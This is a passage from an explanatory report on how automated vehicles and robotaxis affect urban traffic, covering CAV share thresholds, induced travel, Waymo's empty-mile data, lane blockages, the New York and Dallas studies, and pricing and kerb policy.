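One such mechanism is capacity rising to meet demand. With the headways from the earlier capacity table, the example signal passes 600 human-driven vehicles an hour. If 640 vehicles an hour arrive, the queue stops growing once the CAV share reaches 42 percent. If 700 arrive, the share must reach 58 percent. If only 590 arrive, the signal can handle them without CAVs, so there is no threshold. A study that tested only the busiest case would report that benefits begin at 58 percent, but that figure would mainly reflect the level of demand tested.

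Energy use in Rome rises again as the share of connected and automated vehicles grows because cars use more energy at very high speeds. The share at which this happens depends on how fast the road lets them go. The Rome researchers suggest a lower speed limit, which could prevent this increase altogether.

Yavuz and Ozen's figures of 60 and 75 percent are different because they depend on how the score weights its parts. The weights come from the CRITIC method, which gives more weight to a measure that varies widely between scenarios and overlaps little with the others. Adding or removing a scenario can therefore change the weights.

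Suppose, using invented scores, that all-human traffic scores 50 for efficiency and 80 for safety, and traffic with 60 percent CAVs scores 70 and 65. With equal weights, the traffic with CAVs has the higher combined score, 67.5 to 65. If safety counts for 60 percent of the total, all-human traffic scores higher, 68 to 67, although only the weights have changed. Separate results for efficiency, emissions and safety are therefore more useful to a city than the CAV share at which the combined score overtakes that of all-human traffic.

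The general drop in efficiency at low shares has somewhat better support. Garg and colleagues' review found that CAVs usually reduced efficiency below a share of about 25 percent and improved it above about 40 percent. Several mechanisms can cause this drop, including longer gaps behind human drivers and trouble at merges. But those percentages also come from models with similar headway settings, mostly of motorways, so they are not fixed thresholds for city streets.

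### Checks for a reader

Someone handed a finished study can find most of these problems in its settings and results:

- Work out how many vehicles an hour the all-human lane can carry. The study has failed if the answer is far below about 1,800 (per hour of green at a signal) and no measurement explains it.
- Look for the evidence behind the human baseline. A sign of failure is a match to traffic counts alone, with no travel times or speeds.
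- Find the automated car's gap behind a human driver and behind another automated car. The study has failed if it gives no figures, or gives connected cars the same short gap behind everyone.
- Compare the signal timings in the two cases. Failure means new timings for automated traffic and old ones for human drivers.
- Compare the number of vehicles served with the number that wanted to travel. If cars wait outside the model and nobody counts their delay, the travel times are wrong.
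- Divide total fuel and emissions by the number of vehicles. A fall of much more than half, with the same engines, points to an error.
- Set speed against delay. If both fall over the same stretch of road, the study needs to explain why.
- Count the random seeds. One run for each case, or a gain smaller than the spread between runs, leaves the direction of the effect unknown.
- See what happens to the threshold when demand, gaps or score weights change. If the study used only one set of values, its threshold applies only to that set.

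## Counting added trips, empty running and blocked lanes

Most simulations of a rising share of automated vehicles keep the number of trips fixed, and Hou and colleagues note that research on automated traffic often leaves out how travellers respond. But automation can change how much people travel, and robotaxis also drive empty. At low shares, automation adds almost no road capacity, so a few percent more traffic is enough to turn a small gain into a loss.

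### Why automation adds driving

Planners measure a trip's generalised cost, which is the money spent plus the value the traveller puts on the time taken. In an invented example, a commuter who values time at $16 an hour spends $4 and 30 minutes driving to work. The trip costs $4 in money and $8 in time, or $12 in total. If the commuter can work or sleep on the way and minds the time half as much, the total falls by a third, to $8. If people drive 0.3 percent more for every 1 percent fall in generalised cost (also an invented figure), this commuter drives 10 percent more.

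That saving requires a car that needs no supervision. A driver using ACC still has to watch the road, so driving is only slightly less tiring. UT Austin's *Do Autonomous Driving Features Really Make Roads Safer?* (2022) reports that drivers with features such as automatic braking or lane sensing drove more miles than similar drivers without them. This is weak evidence that the features cause extra driving, since people who drive a lot have more reason to buy them.

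When travel time is less of a burden, it is also easier to live far from work, although that effect takes years because people have to move house first. Some added trips come from people who cannot drive now, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. Those trips are also one of the main benefits of the technology, so a city shouldn't count them only as a drawback. Other added car trips replace trips by bus, train, foot or bicycle. Faster roads also attract traffic, however the cars' occupants spend their time. Auld, Zuniga-Garcia and colleagues (2026) study this effect for CACC in *Interactions between Climate Policy and Technology-Influenced Travel Behavior*.

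Private cars may also run empty. A commuter who lives 15 km from work could send the car home to avoid paying for parking and call it back in the evening, which turns 30 km of driving a day into 60. Congestion would rise less than the distance driven, because both empty trips mostly run against the rush-hour flow. But in a dense city with jobs and homes in every district, traffic may be heavy in both directions.

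### The average of 195 estimates

The best-known estimate of the total effect comes from *Navigating the Future of Transportation*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington. It combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average rise of 5.95 percent in vehicle miles travelled (reported in Nordqvist, 2026, *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*). Naz puts the rise at about 5.3 percent for shared automated vehicles and 6.9 percent for unshared ones (reported in Lopez, 2026, *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*).

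If the overall figure is a weighted average of these two, about 60 percent of the weight is on shared vehicles. The 6.9 percent figure is therefore a better starting point for a city that expects most automated cars to be private. "Shared" usually means that different people use the same car in turn, not that strangers ride together, which would reduce traffic.

Estimates vary widely around the average. Mobility Lab summarises an earlier review from the Technical University of Vienna, which estimated that distance driven would rise by 15 to 59 percent if many people owned automated cars. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) reports a warning from Naz and Mattingly that empty running could as much as double the distance driven in a city each day. The 195 estimates average seven or eight per article, and estimates from the same model share its assumptions, so they provide much less evidence than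 195 independent estimates would.

In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) raises the more basic objection that the underlying studies mostly rely on simulations and on travel surveys that predate robotaxis. He argues that they also assume from the start that automation makes travel cheaper, so they almost automatically predict more driving. Riggs would rather use data from working fleets, and points to the falling share of Waymo's miles that are driven empty.

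The objection is partly fair, because a model that assumes people mind travel time half as much is not evidence that they do. But fleet data show only how far robotaxis drive, not how far their passengers would have driven without them, or whether they would have travelled at all. Until someone measures that, 5.95 percent is a reasonable middle case to run alongside a much higher one.

### Whether added capacity offsets added traffic

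In the standard volume-delay formula, congestion delay rises with the fourth power of the ratio of volume to capacity. If traffic grows by 5.95 percent and capacity stays the same, delay grows by a factor of 1.0595⁴, or 1.26. If capacity also grows, the factor is (1.0595 divided by the growth factor of capacity)⁴.

The table uses the lane capacities calculated earlier from invented headways, starting from 1,800 vehicles per hour. The third column adds the full 5.95 percent to traffic at every share, which is crude because a 20 percent share is unlikely to add as much travel as a 50 percent share. The last column treats 5.95 percent as the increase at full adoption and scales it in proportion to the share, which gives 1.2 percent more traffic at a 20 percent share and 3 percent more at 50 percent.

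| Automated share | Change in capacity | Change in delay, 5.95% more traffic | Change in delay, traffic grows with share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, connected | +0.4% | +24% | +3% |
| 20%, not connected | −2% | +36% | +13% |
| 50%, connected | +11% | −17% | −26% |
| 50%, not connected | −5% | +53% | +37% |

Under either assumption, delay rises at a 20 percent share, and at 50 percent it falls only if the cars are connected. To keep delay constant, capacity has to grow by the same percentage as traffic. In the worked example, 5.95 percent more capacity requires a connected share of 40 percent. The share would have to reach 56 percent if traffic grew by 15 percent, and 87 percent if traffic grew by 59 percent.

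These are changes in delay, which is only part of travel time. On the full road in the earlier example, delay is 1.5 minutes of an 11.5-minute trip, so a 26 percent rise in delay makes the whole trip only 3 percent longer. The 26 percent is easy to misreport as a rise in travel time.

At a busy signal, the formula underestimates delay. The example signal can pass 600 vehicles an hour, and 590 arrive. With 5.95 percent more traffic, 625 arrive, and the queue grows by 25 vehicles every hour. The 0.4 percent capacity gain lets only two more vehicles through each hour. With the 11 percent gain, the signal could pass 667, and the queue would not build up.

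The calculation also doesn't adjust the number of trips for the new travel times. Longer delays discourage some people from travelling and shorter ones attract others, so the final change is usually smaller than the one in the table. A full forecast recalculates trips from the new travel times, then travel times from the new trips, and repeats this until the two are consistent.

Some estimates of added travel already include empty running, so adding a robotaxi fleet's empty miles to the 5.95 percent may count them twice.

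### Waymo's empty miles in California

California requires robotaxi operators to report separately the miles they drive while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025. Over those 29 months the company completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles (139 million km), with a passenger on board for 54 percent of the miles.

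The passenger share started at 36 percent and levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. Empty distance per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8 (8.2 km to 4.5). Most of the steady improvement came from shorter drives to pickups, probably because a larger fleet is more likely to have a car nearby. The miles driven while waiting for a request showed no clear trend, so fleet growth alone may not reduce them much.

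Ride-hailing with human drivers is not much better. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that over 40 percent of its miles are empty. The share is lower in New York. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Uber, Lyft and similar cars there drive 1.49 miles for every mile with a passenger, so 33 percent of their miles are empty. The same calculation gives 1.71 for Waymo in California, slightly lower than the 1.75 to 1.82 implied by Abdelhalim's figures for late 2025.

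The effect on traffic depends mostly on what passengers would have done otherwise. This table shows the traffic added when robotaxis drive 1 million miles with passengers, which is 56 percent of all the miles they drive. It assumes routes of the same length and private cars that never drive empty or search for parking.

| What the robotaxi trips replace | Miles no longer driven | Miles added overall |
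|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, 40% empty | 1.67 million | 0.12 million |
| Ride-hailing in New York | 1.49 million | 0.30 million |
| Private cars | 1.00 million | 0.79 million |
| Transit, walking, or no trip | 0 | 1.79 million |

Robotaxis add the most driving when they replace trips on full buses. Waymo's trips in California carry an average of 1.4 passengers. At that rate, 40 people who switched from a bus to robotaxis would need about 29 cars, and the cars would drive a total of 51 miles for every mile they had travelled by bus.

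Responding to critics, a Waymo spokesman told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that empty running in California is falling as the company uses its fleet more efficiently. In Streetsblog USA (2026), a Waymo policy manager argued that California is a poor guide to New York, because a car in a denser city does not have to go far for its next passenger. The manager added that Waymo pays for every empty mile, whereas ride-hailing platforms leave that cost to their drivers.

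The density argument is plausible, and the 33 percent figure for New York's own ride-hailing cars supports it. Waymo's incentive is also real but limited, because the company pays for the electricity and wear on an empty car but not for the delay the car causes other people.

### Stopped cars and blocked lanes

A robotaxi that stops in a lane can do more harm in a few minutes than its empty miles do in a day. Hackaday (2023) describes a car from Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, that stopped at a red light in San Francisco and later failed to move for 13 minutes.

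Suppose that happened in a single lane where 400 vehicles an hour arrive at a signal that can pass 600. After six and a half minutes, 43 cars are waiting, enough to fill a 300-metre block and obstruct the intersection behind. After 13 minutes, 87 are waiting. Once the stopped car moves, the queue shrinks by 200 vehicles an hour, so it takes another 26 minutes to clear. Drivers lose a total of 28 hours. If automation saved every driver on that street 5 seconds, it would take about 50 hours to make up for this one stop.

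Total delay grows with the square of the time the lane is blocked. In the same lane, a one-minute stop to drop off a passenger delays other drivers by about 10 minutes in total, so thirteen such stops add up to 130 minutes of delay, while a single 13-minute stop causes 1,690. How quickly an operator can restart or remove a stalled car therefore matters more than the number of stops. If there is a second lane, drivers can get past, but the street loses part of its capacity.

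Stops are worse when many cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and left many traffic signals dark. Some Waymo cars stopped at or inside intersections and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that so many requests came at once that responses were delayed. A fleet ten times the size would have needed ten times as many responses. Flooding can also affect a whole fleet. Waymo paused operations in May 2026 after an incident on a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Dallas Observer's *SMU report suggests driverless cars could cut congestion in DFW, concerns remain*.

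The same article mentions reports of robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles. Cities need to count these cases separately instead of including them in an average delay, because two minutes lost by an ambulance can matter more than hours lost by everybody else.

The mileage records are little help with any of this. Abdelhalim notes that the published Californian reports are heavily redacted because operators claim confidentiality, which leaves monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles. These totals don't show which street a car blocked or when. A city could keep its own log of where each car stopped, for how long, and whether it held up a bus or an emergency vehicle. To compare how many lanes robotaxis and human drivers block per mile, it would need the same records for human drivers, who double-park every day.

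### The New York and Dallas reports

Two studies publicised in 2026 seem to conflict, mostly because they address different questions. One found that robotaxis would add to New York's traffic, and the other that driverless cars would cut congestion around Dallas. The Dallas details come from *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion*, published by SMU, which led the study.

| | New York | Dallas–Fort Worth |
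|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A transport programme at Hunter College, with Open Plans | Southern Methodist University, with a state transport institute and a consultancy |
| Funding | Announcement names no funder | Partly the regional planning council, whose traffic model the team used |
| Vehicles | Robotaxis joining or replacing for-hire cars | Connected and automated cars as 25, 50 or 100% of traffic |
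| Conditions | Today's for-hire trips | Forecast traffic in 2045, in 13 counties |
| Main assumption | Waymo's Californian driving pattern carries over | Automated cars drive more smoothly and in better coordination |
| Main result | 14.8% more miles for the same passenger miles | 33% less delay at a 100% share |

Open Plans, which campaigns to reduce driving, questions in its report *Robotaxis in NYC* whether robotaxis belong in the city at all. It also shares a parent company with Streetsblog, which covered the report. This background is a reason to check the report's arithmetic, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

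The 14.8 percent figure is the difference in total miles per passenger mile (1.71 against 1.49). Streetsblog NYC describes it as a higher rate of empty running, which understates that gap, because empty miles per passenger mile are 45 percent higher (0.71 against 0.49).

According to Streetsblog NYC, 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles (473,000 km) a day if they joined the existing fleet without replacing any for-hire cars. That is 147 miles per car, a little more than Waymo's California average. If they replaced for-hire cars that carried the same passengers, the ratios above imply an increase of only about 38,000 miles a day. The increase therefore depends far more on how many for-hire cars leave the streets than on the difference in empty running.

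The estimate also depends on how much of their waiting time the cars spend parked. Open Plans puts that share at 58 percent for Waymo's cars in California, and estimates that each percentage-point drop adds 1.5 percent to their empty miles. If they could park for only 33 percent of their waiting time, empty miles would rise by 37 percent.

By contrast, Abdelhalim's article on road pricing for the Eno Center for Transportation, *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, describes 3.5 million hours of waiting between trips in 2025 as empty cruising, none of it in designated parking spaces. But Waymo drove 66.7 million miles in California that year, roughly 30 million of them empty. At 20 mph (32 km/h), those empty miles would take 1.5 million hours, so the cars must have stood still for about 57 percent of the time between trips, presumably at the kerb or in the company's own lots. This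 rough check depends on the assumed speed, but it supports the estimate in the New York report.

The Dallas study included 25 experiments. Communication between cars and traffic signals added little benefit beyond full automation, so nearly all the gain came from smoother driving on major roads. The main result holds only if every car is automated, so it is a poor guide to the next decade.

Added trips could also offset the 33 percent reduction in delay. If that figure is for constant traffic and delay follows the fourth-power formula, 5.95 percent more traffic would shrink the reduction to 16 percent, and about 10.5 percent more would cancel it. Mattingly, who works in the same metropolitan area, told Lopez that more driving would probably worsen congestion there unless policy moved some travel to other times of day.

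The Dallas study tested one change in travel patterns, in which households and jobs gradually move from the centre to the edge of the region or to other cities. Total hours driven fell by at least 19 percent. A 33 percent cut in delay could produce this fall by itself only if delay made up 58 percent of all driving time, so the relocation probably contributes a good deal. People who move to another city no longer add to the region's driving, and commutes need not lengthen when jobs move out with their workers. The scenario is more favourable than the usual concern about sprawl, in which homes move out but jobs stay in the centre.

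### Pricing and kerb rules

A city can influence most of these results. In the commuting example, automation made a trip $4 cheaper, so a $4 charge would cancel the added driving. It would also cancel the traveller's gain, so a smaller charge limited to busy roads and hours makes more sense. Rodier, Jaller and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Vehicles are Expected to Increase Driving and Emissions Without Policy Intervention*, also concluded that road pricing could counteract the harmful effects of automation. In their simulations, these effects included more driving and could include less transit use.

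For robotaxis, Abdelhalim proposes a fee per mile, which would be easy to collect because operators already track and report their mileage. A flat annual fee on electric cars, as in a bill before the US House of Representatives, would be the same for a taxi that drives 47,000 miles a year as for a family car. Abdelhalim estimates that driving Waymo's 2025 mileage in ordinary petrol SUVs would have raised over $2.7 million in fuel taxes. That is about 4 cents a mile, or 11 cents for the empty miles of a typical trip. A fee at that level would help pay for roads but do little to discourage empty running.

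Parking charges can increase empty driving if a city introduces them alone. Abdelhalim estimates that Waymo's waiting time would have cost $17 million to $27 million in parking fees, which works out at roughly $5 to $8 an hour. If a robotaxi can either park for $6 an hour or circle at 10 mph at a hypothetical running cost of 25 cents a mile, circling is cheaper, at $2.50 an hour. The city would have to charge more than 35 cents per empty mile to make parking cheaper.

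The alternative is to give robotaxis somewhere to wait. Waymo's policy manager says researchers at two University of California campuses modelled this at the company's request and found that letting cars wait at the kerb cut empty miles by more than 60 percent. Streetsblog NYC (2026) cites a study in which banning kerbside waiting raised total daily mileage by nearly 60 percent. The first figure covers only empty miles, while the second covers all miles. Both could hold in the same city if about 40 percent of miles were empty with kerbside waiting and 62 percent without it.

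Waymo says it prefers off-street lots, leaves no more than one waiting car on each side of a block and avoids returning to the same space repeatedly. A permit could make such limits binding on every operator. The kerb is also where buses stop, vans unload and cyclists ride, so the benefit depends on what the waiting cars displace. Replacing a parked private car makes little difference to traffic, but blocking a bus stop or loading bay could push other vehicles into the traffic lane.

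A city could limit the number of robotaxis directly by capping fleet size. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) already reviews periodically whether to issue more for-hire licences, considering congestion among other factors. If robotaxis needed the same licences, the city could tie their number to how many human-driven for-hire cars left the streets. A strict limit would mean longer waits for passengers and, with fewer cars to choose from, longer empty drives to reach them.
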